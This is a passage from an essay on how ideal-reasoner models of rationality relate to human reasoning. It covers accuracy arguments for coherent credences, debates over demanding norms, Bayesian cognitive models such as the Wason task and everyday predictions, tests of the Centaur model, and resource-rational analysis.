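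Carr's case about excuses is persuasive. It is harder to accept that the ideal itself is free of convention, because one of her own examples has nothing to do with human limits. One person needs to see 19 quokkas with black noses, and none without, before she is 80% confident that all quokkas have them. Another person needs to see 23. Each expects her own standard to be more accurate, and Carr suggests that communities settle such ties by convention. But a reasoner with unlimited computing power would also need a standard for quokkas, and computing power would not provide one. Carr is not sure that these ties are real, and she acknowledges in a footnote that, if they are, some theories of ideal belief may be partly conventional too. The part of the ideal that is free of convention might then include logic and coherence but not how quickly to generalise.

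Carr's account also suggests a reply to Sen's hiker. She denies that the belief state closest to the ideal is always the next best, so knowing which state is best doesn't by itself tell us how to compare two others. But she thinks a full account of ordinary rationality needs the ideal, along with the psychology of human limits and the facts about our conventions. She argues that those conventions exist to help us find the truth, and that if we had fewer limits, the conventions that served us best would be closer to the ideal rules. This explains how the ideal and ordinary standards are related, but someone who wants to reason better also needs to know which changes would be improvements.

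### What coherence does for accuracy

One way to decide is to ask which changes bring a person's credences closer to the truth. Suppose Mia has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow (call this A) and 0.5 that it will not. Her credences add up to 1.2 instead of 1, so they are incoherent. We can measure her error by squaring the difference between each credence and the proposition's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false), then adding the results. If it rains, her error is 0.3² + 0.5², or 0.34. The table compares her with two people whose credences are coherent.

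| Credences in A and not-A | Error if A is true | Error if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 (Mia) | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 are more accurate than Mia's whether or not it rains, so she can work out without looking at a forecast that she would do better to switch.

A graph shows why Mia gains exactly 0.02 in both columns. Each pair of credences is a point, with the credence in A on one axis and the credence in not-A on the other. The coherent pairs lie on the line from (1, 0), the right answer if it rains, to (0, 1), the right answer if it doesn't. Mia's point lies off the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.6, 0.4). By Pythagoras' theorem, her squared distance from either right answer is the squared distance to that nearest point, 0.02, plus the squared distance from there to the right answer. Moving to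 the nearest point removes the 0.02 and leaves the rest unchanged, whether or not it rains.

The result holds for any finite number of propositions. Every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is more accurate whatever turns out to be true, and no coherent set has such a rival. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce began using such results to argue that rational credences are coherent. The argument relies only on the value of accuracy, not on anyone placing bets.

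The argument depends on how we measure error. If we added up the plain differences without squaring them, Mia would score 0.8 if it rained and 1.2 if it didn't, and so would someone with credences of 0.6 and 0.4. No coherent pair would beat hers in both cases. But defenders of the argument can reject this measure because it rewards exaggeration. A person who is 60% confident of rain would expect a smaller plain error from a credence of 1 (an average of 0.40) than from her own credence of 0.6 (an average of 0.48). With squared errors, she expects her own credence to do best. This is a good reason to prefer squared error to plain error, but other measures also have this property, and they can differ on which coherent credences are better than Mia's.

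### Getting closer to an ideal

Mia may lose accuracy by becoming coherent. The credences of 0.5 and 0.5 in the bottom row of the table are coherent, but if it rains they are less accurate than her incoherent ones. The only coherent pairs that are sure to improve on hers have a credence in rain between about 0.59 and 0.61.

A person with thousands of connected opinions will never be fully coherent, so it matters whether becoming less incoherent benefits her. Staffel (2019) addresses this question in *Unsettled Thoughts*. According to *Settling the Unsettled*, an article about the book, its two main claims are that rationality comes in degrees and that imperfect thinkers should try to approximate the ideal. Staffel claims that less irrational credences are generally more accurate and better at guiding action.

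*Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (De Bona and Staffel, 2017) proves that certain ways of reducing incoherence always improve accuracy. Moving straight towards the nearest coherent credences is the safe way, and it helps even a person who stops partway. If Mia stops at 0.65 and 0.45, her error falls to 0.325 if it rains and 0.725 if it doesn't. She is also less exposed to bad bets. With her original credences, she would pay $120 for a pair of bets that returns $100 whatever happens. Now she would pay $110.

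This gives a real thinker a reason to care about an ideal she will never reach, but the guarantee covers only the direct route. Mia can find that route by subtracting the same amount from both credences. A person with thousands of connected opinions would have to do the kind of calculation that was already too hard for her.

Economists call a related danger the problem of the *second best*. When a person or a market cannot meet all the conditions of an ideal, meeting one more of them can make things worse. *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be* argues that such problems arise for Bayesian thinkers and for communities that divide up the work of inquiry.

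In the medical case, for example, the right credence was 1% before the test and about 9% after a positive result. Suppose a doctor makes two mistakes by starting at 10% and ignoring the result. Her credence stays at 10%, which is almost exactly right.

| What the doctor does | Credence after a positive test |
|---|---|
| Starts at 10% and ignores the test | 10% |
| Starts at 10% and conditionalises | 53% |
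| Starts at 1% and ignores the test | 1% |
| Starts at 1% and conditionalises | 9% |

Correcting either mistake alone takes her further from the right answer. Teaching her to conditionalise does more harm, because it leaves her more than 40 percentage points too high. If the test had been negative, the same lesson would have helped by moving her from 10% to about 1%, when the right answer is 0.1%. So whether a partial reform helps can depend on the case. Carr's fallback rule is sensible here. It says that a doctor who finds that her starting credence was unreasonable should move to 9% after the positive test instead of conditionalising from that credence.

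The example counts against measuring progress by the number of ideal rules a person obeys. It doesn't count against Staffel's measure, which is how far the person's credences are from the ideal ones, because 53% is further from 9% than 10% is. Carr's Fictional Lagrange is a harder case for Staffel, because our ordinary standards favour someone who suspends judgment about the theorem over someone who leaps to the truth. Carr suggests that the two accounts are compatible, because hers describes the standards people use and Staffel's could be a proposal for the standards they ought to use.

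### Norms and conveniences

The accuracy argument supports coherence, but the ideal reasoner has many other features. In *Idealisations in normative models*, Colyvan (2013) argues that the so-called norms of rationality are very often idealisations that theorists adopt for convenience. He compares them to the assumption of incompressibility in fluid mechanics. Nobody thinks that water ought to be incompressible, and on his view we shouldn't assume that people ought to have every feature of the ideal reasoner. Carr, by contrast, holds that the norms of ideal epistemology are genuine norms, not approximations to truer ones.

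We can make progress on this disagreement by asking which features the accuracy argument supports. The argument compares people who have credences in the same propositions, so it gives no reason to criticise someone who has never considered whether it will rain. It therefore doesn't support having a credence in every proposition. A feature like this may well be a convenience, as Colyvan says.

The case for logical omniscience is less clear. The phrase "whatever turns out to be true" covers only what is logically possible, and a theorem cannot turn out to be false. Someone with credences of 0.5 in a theorem and 0.5 in its negation has an error of 0.50, which would fall to zero if she became certain of the theorem, so by the standard of the accuracy argument she does worse than she could. But before anyone has found a proof, she has no way of telling which of the two to be certain of, whereas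 Mia could discover her improvement with simple arithmetic. *Settling the Unsettled* uses the same example to ask whether a credence of 0.5 in an unproved theorem is really irrational. The accuracy argument shows that omniscience would be good to have, but we would need a further argument to show that we are at fault for lacking it.

Beck and Jahn propose that we can trust a model in new cases once it fits our settled judgments, and this might seem to supply that argument. The model of a coherent reasoner matches our verdict on Yasho and many other simple cases, and it extends the pattern to statements whose connection would take five hundred pages to prove.

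The dispute is over whether the pattern should continue that far, so Roussos's complaint that the proposal doesn't identify the domain in which a model is reliable matters a good deal. People who criticise Yasho don't usually criticise the mathematicians who were unsure about Fermat's Last Theorem, which suggests that the pattern stops before five hundred pages.

Roussos also objects that a model which merely fits our judgments cannot explain them. The accuracy argument can at least explain what is wrong with Yasho's credences. Suppose he has a credence of 0.5 that Sonya is both an activist and an accountant, and 0.3 that she is an accountant. He would be more accurate with 0.4 in each, whether she is both, only an accountant, or not an accountant. With this kind of explanation, we also know to check in a new case whether the thinker could have found the improvement.

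### Can a norm demand too much?

Many Bayesians would still call the mathematicians' uncertainty irrational, but excuse it. In an article on highly demanding norms, Smartt describes the common defence that people who fail to be omniscient or coherent break a genuine norm, but are sometimes blameless for doing so. This softens the verdict on the mathematicians, but it leaves the norm unchanged and doesn't help them decide what to believe about the theorem.

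Smartt (2025), in *Formal epistemology without demandingness*, argues that formal epistemologists should want more than this. He agrees with Roussos that they are building normative models. He says that one role of such models is to provide guidance, which is a key difference from descriptive models. We can therefore legitimately object to a norm that is too demanding for anyone to use. He also argues that models in epistemology can provide guidance, so philosophers can keep the formal methods without the excessive demands.

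In *Epistemology Without Guidance*, Hughes argues the opposite, that we should not consider how usable a theory's advice is when choosing between theories of how we ought to believe. He applies this view to the dispute over idealisation in Bayesian epistemology.

Whether a model should give usable advice depends on its purpose. Roussos counts a model as normative if people use it to guide action, evaluate beliefs or explore what a possible norm would imply. The demand for guidance is fair when someone offers the model as advice. It has less force when people use the model only for evaluation, such as judging which of the answers given by Gigerenzer's gynaecologists were correct. Smartt's argument is strongest against philosophers who tell people they ought to be logically omniscient but offer nothing they could do about it.

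Gigerenzer's natural frequencies show that a demanding standard can support usable advice. We need Bayes' rule to know that counting people gives the right answer, but doctors can do the counting without thinking about the rule.

### Laws and tools

People outside academic philosophy have argued about the same question in terms of laws and tools. *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, starts from an exchange on Twitter. David Chapman, a critic of rationalism, defined it as any claim that there is an ultimate criterion of correct or optimal thinking. In his view, rationality is "a bag of tricks" that are more or less applicable in different situations. The writer Julia Galef replied that one normative model is correct in theory, that no single rule can approximate it in practice, and that we can look for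 collections of tricks that bring us closer to it.

Yudkowsky uses a maze to defend the idea of a single standard. Every maze that can be crossed has at least one shortest path, whether or not anyone inside can find it. A walker with a poor memory might sensibly keep her left hand on the wall, which will get her out if walls connect the entrance to the exit. Her route may not be the shortest, and knowing this might lead her to write a phone app that counts steps and maps the maze. She can use the shortest path as a standard for comparing the app with the left-hand rule, although neither method consists of taking that path.

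The example also contains a second-best problem. If the maze's owner truthfully tells the walker that a right turn is on the shortest path, the walker may still be wiser to follow her rule and turn left, because departing from it once could leave her circling a separate island of walls forever. Yudkowsky concludes that a person can accept the ideal as a standard and still be right not to imitate it at a particular junction.

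Yudkowsky makes the same point with engines. No engine that runs on a difference in temperature can be more efficient than a Carnot engine, an idealised design that nobody can build. This limit applies to every such engine that engineers do build, whether or not they admire the Carnot engine or think about it. Thinking about it can show them where they are losing heat. Yudkowsky regards the Bayesian rules as laws of this kind, and says that no other way of revising one's beliefs has a higher expected score for accuracy. He suggests that readers who dislike ideals should treat this as a fact about all methods, including those not described in Bayesian terms.

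Each side makes concessions. Yudkowsky admits that some people mistake their favourite method for the ideal, and that the shortest path is the best one only for someone who cares about nothing but distance. It may include stairs, which a person in a wheelchair can't use, and someone with a bicycle may get to the exit sooner by riding round the outside. He thinks that people should be able to think in terms of both laws and tools, and that some enthusiasts for law would benefit from a lecture on tools.

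Chapman conceded this after Galef quoted a paper that used Baron's distinction between normative and prescriptive models. He said the distinction was new to him and called it useful and "maybe key". It allows him to agree that doctors should learn to count people instead of applying a formula, without denying that the formula gives the right answer. He then suggested that the real disagreement might be over whether a normative theory is a good thing if nobody could achieve it even in principle.

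Yudkowsky has the stronger argument on that question. Staffel's results and the Carnot engine both show how an unreachable standard can help people improve. But Chapman also objected to the idea of an ultimate criterion, and the maze makes that idea look simpler than it is. Every path through the maze has a definite length, so one path can be shortest. The rules of coherence don't single out one best set of credences. They rule out Mia's 0.7 and 0.5, but allow 0.6 and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, and even 0.99 and 0.01.

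Yudkowsky's law about revising beliefs has a similar gap, because a thinker calculates her expected score from the credences she already has. The doctor who starts at 10% expects to be most accurate by moving to 53%, but she can't use the law to find out whether 10% was the wrong place to start. Somebody must also formulate the problem before the law applies to it, and Chapman especially cares about that part of thinking. He can therefore accept every theorem about coherence and still deny that together they are an ultimate criterion of good thinking. Yudkowsky can answer that an engineer can't work out what to build from the laws of thermodynamics either, but would still be foolish to ignore them.

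## What happened when psychologists modelled people as ideal reasoners?

Yudkowsky and Chapman argued about the ideal reasoner as a standard for judging how people think. Since about 1990, many psychologists have also used it to predict how people think. They work out what a good reasoner would do with a problem, then check whether people do it. This approach looks unpromising, since most of the gynaecologists Gigerenzer tested gave answers far from the correct 9%.

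Psychologists still had a reason to model people as ideal reasoners. People and other animals clearly cope well with the world, and Chater (1999) argues that their success in finding patterns would be a mystery if their methods had no justification. He says an explanation of such an ability must describe a method that ought to work and must agree, at least roughly, with what people do. The same model is then both normative and descriptive, so Baron's warning against deriving the standard from what people do applies.

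### Starting from the problem

The neuroscientist David Marr, in his book *Vision* (1982), separated three levels at which we can explain a system that processes information. The screening test illustrates them:

- *Computational.* What problem does the system solve, and why is its answer the right one? Here the problem is to find how likely a patient with a positive result is to be ill, and Bayes' rule explains why the answer is 9%.
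- *Algorithmic.* What steps does the system follow? A doctor can put percentages into the formula or count people out of 1,000.
- *Implementational.* What physically carries out the steps? It could be a brain or a pocket calculator.

A doctor and a calculator can solve the same problem by different steps, so an explanation at the computational level does not specify those steps. Marr still thought the computational level was the best place to start, because it is hard to understand the steps without knowing what they are for.

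The psychologist John Anderson turned this into a method, *rational analysis*, which explains a mental ability by working out the best solution to the problem it faces. His procedure, from *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990), has six steps:

1. State the goal of the ability.
2. Describe the environment in which it operates.
3. Assume as little as possible about the limits on computation.
4. Derive the best response.
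5. Compare it with what people do.
6. If the two disagree, revise the earlier steps and try again.

Anderson applied the method to forgetting. If memory is meant to keep what we are likely to need ready, we should forget things about as fast as they stop coming up. He and Lael Schooler (1991) counted the words in New York Times headlines. The longer a word had been absent, the less likely it was to appear the next day, and the curve resembled the one for how people's recall fades. So forgetting may be a sensible policy, whatever brain process produces it.

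The sixth step is ordinary science, but analysts can abuse it. They can make a lot of behaviour look optimal by redescribing the goal and the environment after seeing the data.

### The four cards

Peter Wason devised the best-known test of reasoning in the 1960s. The experimenter lays out four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible faces are A, K, 2 and 7. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other".

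The logical answer is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. The 2 can't break it, whatever is on the back. Oaksford and Chater (1994) cite figures in which only 4% of people chose A and 7, while 46% chose A and 2, and 33% chose A alone. Psychologists took these results as strong evidence that people are illogical.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, Oaksford and Chater argue that people treat the task as a choice about which evidence to collect. Their everyday example is the hypothesis that eating tripe makes people sick. To test it, you have to decide who is worth questioning: someone who has eaten tripe (the A card), someone who hasn't (K), someone who feels sick (2) or someone who feels well (7).

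Suppose that 100 people in a group of 1,000 have eaten tripe, and that one in ten of the others feels sick. You think it equally likely that tripe always causes sickness and that it makes no difference.

- If tripe always causes sickness, 190 people feel sick, and 100 of them (53%) have eaten it. If it makes no difference, 100 people feel sick and only ten of them (10%) have eaten it. What a sick person ate is therefore useful evidence.
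- Someone who feels well certainly hasn't eaten tripe if it always causes sickness. If it makes no difference, there is a 10% chance that she has. She will probably say no either way, and you will have learnt little.

Oaksford and Chater measure a question's value by how much uncertainty its answer removes on average, in bits. You start with one bit of uncertainty, so an answer that settled the matter would be worth 1 bit. Their formula gives these values for the example, and for a version in which half the people eat tripe and half of the others feel sick.

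| Whom you ask | Card | Rare (one in ten) | Common (one in two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has eaten tripe | A | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Feels sick | 2 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Feels well | 7 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Hasn't eaten tripe | K | 0 | 0 |

The two logically correct cards, A and 7, are the most informative when both properties in the rule are common, but the 2 is more informative than the 7 when both are rare. Oaksford and Chater assume that people treat the properties in a rule as rare unless they have reason not to, because properties in causal relations usually are rare. Under this assumption, the model ranks the cards in the same order as people's choices. Across 34 versions of the task with 845 participants, people chose the A card 89% of the time, the 2 card 62%, the 7 card 25% and the K card 16%.

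The model also fits what people do when the rule is "if there is an A on one side, there is *not* a 2 on the other". They prefer the 2 to the 7, which is now the logical choice. The usual explanation was that people simply pick the cards mentioned in the rule. Oaksford and Chater point out that "not a 2" covers a large class of numbers, so the second property in the rule is no longer rare, and the 2, which could break the rule, becomes more informative.

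Oaksford and Chater's reanalysis replaced the standard that people had failed to meet with one that they do meet. The new standard had independent support, since philosophers of science had already given up the idea that scientists should only look for evidence that could refute a hypothesis, and statisticians had already developed the theory of choosing informative experiments. The assumption that the properties named in a rule are rare is harder to accept for the cards themselves. Half of all whole numbers are even, so people who treat even numbers as rare are applying an everyday habit where it doesn't fit. Oaksford and Chater acknowledge that a good fit provides only an organised description of behaviour, and that whether the behaviour is rational depends on whether the analysis has described the environment correctly.

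Other psychologists objected immediately. Jonathan Evans and David Over called the account normatively incorrect and said it could not fit certain experiments. Donald Laming argued that a correct Bayesian analysis would agree with logic. Oaksford and Chater replied in *Rational explanation of the selection task* (1996) that an equivalent measure of information removes the normative objection, and they modified the model to fit the experiments. Their later review, *Optimal data selection*, concludes that "some version" of the model still gives the best account of the task. Readers should be a little cautious about that conclusion, because a model's fit to new results is weaker evidence for it when the model keeps being changed to fit them.

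### Guessing how long things last

A better test would fix the description of the environment before anyone looked at the answers. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) came close in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*. They asked students to predict, for example, how much a film would take in total if it had taken $10 million so far, or how long a cake would need in the oven if it had already been in for 35 minutes.

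To answer as an ideal reasoner would, you need a *prior*, the credences you hold before seeing the evidence. Here the prior covers how much films make in general, which roughly follows a power law, with most films making modest sums and a few making enormous ones. The prior credence in a total of T is therefore proportional to 1/T^γ, where the exponent γ (gamma) controls how quickly large totals become unlikely.

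Suppose you come across something at a random moment, when it has reached t. The best guess at its total follows in four steps.

1. You could have met something with a total of T at any point between 0 and T. The chance of meeting it at exactly t is therefore proportional to 1/T, and it is zero if T is less than t.
2. By Bayes' rule, you multiply this by the prior. Your new credence in T is proportional to 1/T^(γ+1), for totals of at least t.
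3. Adding up the credences above any value x gives the probability that the total exceeds x, which is (t/x)^γ.
4. The median guess is the x that the total is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. Setting (t/x)^γ to one half gives x = 2^(1/γ) × t.

Under a power law, the ideal prediction for a total is always the same multiple of what you have seen so far. If the exponent γ is 1, the multiple is 2. For real film takings it is about 1.5, which corresponds to a γ of about 1.7. A film that has taken $40 million so far should end up with about $60 million, and one that has taken $6 million with about $9 million.

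The same rule gives absurd predictions for life spans. In Griffiths and Tenenbaum's example, it predicts that a girl of 10 will die at 15 and her grandfather of 75 at 112. Life spans cluster around an average of about 75, so the best guess is about 75 for a young person and a little more than his present age for an old man. The reigns of pharaohs follow a third pattern, for which the best guess is the years so far plus a constant. An ideal reasoner therefore multiplies, stays near the average or adds, depending on the topic, and someone who used one rule for everything would get most topics wrong.

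Each student in two groups, one of 208 and the other of 142, answered one question on each of five topics. The researchers varied the figure in the question, so some students heard about a man of 18 and others about a man of 96. They collected the real distributions from public records, including 5,302 films and 619 cake recipes, and compared an ideal reasoner's guesses with the students' median guesses.

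The students' median predictions were indistinguishable from the ideal for life spans, film takings, film running times, the lengths of poems and the terms of members of the US House of Representatives. They were also close for cake baking times, although these follow no simple curve. The researchers had to drop a question about the length of a marriage because 52% of the students said it would last for ever.

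The students' guesses for pharaohs were too high. Another 35 students put a typical reign at 30 years, about twice the true figure. For a pharaoh who has ruled for 11 years, the records imply a total reign of about 17 years, while a prior based on the students' figure implies about 23. With that mistaken prior, the model's predictions matched the students' guesses well. On this account, the students reasoned correctly from a false belief about ancient Egypt.

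### A wise crowd of people who know little

Each student gave only one answer per topic, so the model matched the median answer of a group. Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadi Homaei (2008) showed that this may reveal little about any one student. In their model, each person remembers only two examples, such as the ages at which two relatives died. Asked when a man of 50 will die, the person ignores any remembered age below 50 and gives the lowest of the rest. If both ages are below 50, the person adds a fixed percentage to 50.

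Someone who remembers deaths at 70 and 89 will say 70. Someone who remembers deaths at 14 and 36 can use only the percentage. Neither knows how life spans are distributed, but their memories are random draws from the real distribution, so the answers of a large class together contain information that no single student has. This model reproduced the students' medians more precisely than the Bayesian one did.

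The ideal reasoner may be a good model of the class but a bad model of each student, because of the cancelling out that Elgin describes.

Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, devised a way to tell an ideal reasoner from someone who relies on a few memories. They asked each of 35 people 20 questions on each of eight topics, and used each answer to set the next question on that topic. If you predicted that a man would live to 80, the next man you heard about had a random age between 0 and 80. Suppose a person remembers only deaths at 70 and 89. Once she says 70, every later man is 70 or younger, so she says 70 from then on. In simulations of people with two memories, between 94% and 100% had settled on one answer within ten questions for most topics, and 77% had for film takings. An ideal reasoner's answers keep changing with the question. If she picks each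 answer at random according to her credences, the distribution of her answers will eventually match her prior, whatever the first question was.

The participants' answers looked more like the Bayesian reasoner's. On average, the spread of their answers differed from the Bayesian prediction by 11.1 and from the two-memory prediction by 30.1. These averages combine years, lines of verse and millions of dollars, and films account for most of the gap between them. Without films, the figures are about 6.4 and 11.1. The two-memory model did slightly better for life spans and poems.

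This is good evidence against the idea that people rely on one fixed pair of examples. It doesn't rule out that they recall a few different examples each time, because their answers would then vary too. Lewandowsky and colleagues note that the two-memory model could be made to fit the evidence this way, but only by dropping its claim that each person knows so little.

### Did the modellers choose their successes?

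By this time, psychologists had built Bayesian models of word learning, speech perception, motor control and much else, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Three attacks on the programme followed in quick succession.

In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Matt Jones and Bradley Love complained that many Bayesian modellers explained behaviour from the environment alone, and often didn't measure that environment. They compared this approach to behaviourism, an earlier school that avoided discussing what goes on inside the mind. Several leading Bayesians, including Chater and Griffiths, replied that nobody was a fundamentalist and that they, too, wanted to connect Marr's levels.

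That reply settles what Bayesians want, but it leaves unexplained how people reach their answers. The results of the everyday-predictions study, for example, could come from students who have absorbed a whole distribution or from students who recall a few examples each time. Anyone who wants to know how a student arrives at an answer needs evidence about the steps, and so does a teacher who wants to improve the answers.

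Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis (2012) raised the worry about Anderson's sixth step in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*. A Bayesian modeller chooses a prior and a likelihood (how probable each piece of evidence would be under each hypothesis). If she can choose them after seeing the results, she can fit almost anything. A simpler model that isn't Bayesian might also fit as well, and Mozer and his colleagues had already supplied one.

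Griffiths and three colleagues replied that the Bayesian framework is a way to generate hypotheses, not a claim that people are optimal. They said that arguments for optimality were rare, gave the everyday-predictions study as one example, and agreed that such an argument needs strong constraints on the model.

| Source of the prior | Topics | What a match with the answers shows |
|---|---|---|
| Public records | Films, poems, life spans, terms in Congress, cakes | The answers suit the real world |
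| Other students' estimates | Pharaohs' reigns | The answers suit what students believe |
| The answers themselves | Time on hold | Very little, since the match was the aim |

Nobody knew the true distribution of time spent on hold, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum looked for the prior that best fitted the students' guesses. They found a power law with a γ of 2.43, under which a caller who has waited three minutes should expect to wait four in total. If we already trust the model, we can infer from this prior what people believe about queues, but because the prior was chosen to fit their guesses, the fit can't also be a reason to trust the model.

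The charge of choosing priors after the fact is therefore wrong about most of this study, but it holds for any model whose prior has no independent support. Griffiths and his colleagues can call such a model a hypothesis about what people assume, but they then lose the explanation that made rational analysis attractive, namely that people respond as they do because it is the best response. Even in this study, nobody measured the likelihood. It rests on the assumption that we are equally likely to meet a man at any point in his life, which is strange for the insurance customers in the question.

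Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis (2013), in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, said that Bayesian modellers are also selective about which tasks they model. People are good at judging whether a tower of blocks will fall, and a probabilistic model fits their judgments. But they are often bad at judging which way a loaded balance beam will tip, so a reader who saw only the papers about towers would overestimate people's intuitive physics. Marcus and Davis added that modellers vary the rule for turning credences into answers. Some models give the best answer, while others pick answers at random in proportion to their probability.

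The everyday predictions are an example of this second practice. Griffiths and Tenenbaum assumed that people answer with the median, which makes the best use of what they know. Lewandowsky and colleagues assumed that each person draws an answer at random from her credences, which makes her less accurate than she could be. Both assumptions fitted the data at hand.

Noah Goodman and colleagues (2015) replied to Marcus and Davis that there is no single optimal analysis of a task. They argued that every choice in a model is a hypothesis about the mind, and that revising bad hypotheses is how science normally proceeds. This is a fair defence of the individual models, but it doesn't support the general claim that human thinking is close to optimal, because successes can't establish that unless somebody has also counted the failures. Thorstad notes that Bayesian accounts have done much less well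 at explaining how people monitor their own thinking and how they perceive risk.

### Prediction without an ideal

A researcher who only wants to predict behaviour can avoid these arguments by dropping the ideal reasoner and fitting a very large model to what people do. Marcel Binz and colleagues did this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Nature, 2025). Griffiths co-authored both the paper and its preprint, Binz, Akata and colleagues' *Centaur* (2024).

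The team built Centaur by taking a language model, a system that has learnt to predict the next word in text, and training it further on written transcripts of 160 psychological experiments. The transcripts contain more than ten million choices by more than 60,000 people. Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think* lists risk-taking, learning from rewards and moral dilemmas among the topics.

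In almost every experiment, Centaur was better than existing models built for the task at predicting the choices of people whose data it had not seen. It also handled some changes to the tasks. For example, it learnt from people choosing between two slot machines and then produced humanlike choices among three, according to Kritik Bakış's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*. It predicted people's moves in four economic games with 64% accuracy, but only 35% for artificial players with matched statistics. Binz and colleagues also report that training on human choices brought the model's internal activity closer to activity in human brains.

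Bowers, the critic of Bayesian models, calls Centaur "absurd". He and his colleagues tested its short-term memory and found that it could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. The cognitive scientist Federico Adolfi describes the 160 experiments Centaur was fitted to as "a grain of sand in the infinite pool of cognition" (quoted in ArnoldIT's *The human mind in software it is alive*, 2025). A model fitted to past experiments may not behave like people in other tasks, and the memory test suggests that the difference can be large.

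Wei Liu and Nai Ding ran a more pointed test in December 2025. They replaced the description of a task with an instruction to choose option A. A person would have chosen A, but Centaur kept giving the answers from the original experiment, according to SciTechDaily's *Did Scientists Overestimate AI’s Ability To Think Like Humans?*. Liu and Ding suspect that it had learnt statistical patterns in the data without understanding the tasks. The Brighter Side of News' *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human* adds that Centaur still did best with the original descriptions, so it was not ignoring them altogether. The result is most damaging to Binz's proposal to try out new experiments on Centaur before running them on people, because a new experiment often differs from an old one in its instructions.

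Two other papers question whether even perfect prediction would show that a model captures human thinking. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour but not of cognition, because it proposes no mechanism and could be fitted equally well to data with regular patterns from a source that doesn't think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that a system that doesn't think may produce the same outputs as one that does, so inferring humanlike thinking from matching outputs needs justification.

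These objections also partly apply to the ideal reasoner, because Griffiths and Tenenbaum matched outputs without proposing a mechanism. But their model gives a reason for each answer. We multiply to predict film takings but not life spans because the two have different distributions. If film takings began to cluster around an average, we could use the model to work out how a sensible person's guesses should change. A version of Centaur trained on gynaecologists might predict their answers to the screening question, but it wouldn't show that most of them were wrong.

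Aiming for correct answers can even make predictions of people's behaviour less accurate. Binz and colleagues have since helped assemble a larger collection, Psych-201, with about 208,000 participants. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports that language models trained only on text become worse at predicting these people after further training as assistants. The researchers suggest that the further training pushes the models towards more helpful or normatively correct answers, which people often don't give.

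Centaur is most promising as a benchmark for simpler models. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from experts of differing reliability. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert only to break a tie. Binz and colleagues then looked for choices that Centaur had predicted but this rule had not. In many of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The team replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, and the new model predicted choices as well as Centaur did but was still simple enough to understand. The new model describes how people weigh the experts, but to judge whether they give the most reliable expert enough weight, we would again have to work out what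 an ideal reasoner would do with the same ratings, given how reliable each expert is.

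## Can a thinker's limits be built into the model?

An ideal reasoner can examine every option before she chooses, because thinking takes her no time or effort. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon objected that no real person can reason this way. He argued that a rational way of deciding must suit both the environment and the limits of the mind, an idea known as *bounded rationality*. His best-known example is *satisficing*, or taking the first option that is good enough. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) describes a person who faces seven gambles and wants to win at least $5. If every payoff of the second gamble lies between $5.50 and $9.75, she may take it without looking at the remaining five.

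Lieder and Griffiths complain that researchers often use "bounded rationality" loosely. If we say only that a doctor has limited time and memory, we haven't said which procedure she follows or should follow, because many procedures fit those limits. Lieder and Griffiths want a model that singles one out.

### The best procedure a thinker can run

Their proposal is *resource-rational analysis*. A thinker is *resource-rational* if she makes the best use of her limited time and computation, weighing how much she uses against what she gains. The idea comes from artificial intelligence, where a program is "bounded-optimal" for a machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. Some program always meets this standard, unlike the standard of logical omniscience, which no human can meet.

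For a single decision, the formula is roughly this:

h* = the h in H that maximises E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of h]

H is the set of procedures the thinker's brain can carry out. E is an average over what might happen, and u measures how good the resulting decision or judgment is. Each procedure has a penalty that depends on how long it takes, how much mental capacity it ties up, and what else the thinker could have done with that time and capacity. The best procedure, h*, has the highest expected benefit after subtracting its penalty.

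The method has five steps:

1. Describe the problem and its ideal solution.
2. Propose a set of procedures the mind might use, what they cost, and how much accuracy is worth.
3. Find the procedure that makes the best trade-off.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. Revise the first two steps and repeat, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

Anderson's rational analysis assumes as little as possible about a thinker's limits. An analysis that builds those limits into the model treats them as half of the problem to be solved. It produces a procedure as well as a set of answers, so it can predict how long people take and what kinds of mistakes they make.

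### One sample or three?

In *One and Done?* (2014), Vul, Goodman and colleagues apply the idea to a driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel to the airport. Suppose that, given everything she knows about the traffic, the bridge has a 70% chance of being faster. An ideal reasoner always takes the bridge and is right 70% of the time.

A real driver may be unable to calculate the 0.7, but she can imagine how the traffic might be today. Suppose the bridge is faster in 70% of the situations that come to her mind. Each situation she imagines is a *sample* from her belief, and she takes whichever route is faster in most of her samples.

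With one sample, she chooses the bridge 70% of the time and is right in 70% of those cases, and she chooses the tunnel 30% of the time and is right in 30% of those, so overall she is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). With three samples, a majority favours the bridge 78.4% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3), which makes her right 61.4% of the time.

| Number of samples | Chooses the bridge | Is right | Gain per extra sample |
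|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a coin toss) | 50% | 50% | – |
| 1 | 70% | 58% | 0.080 |
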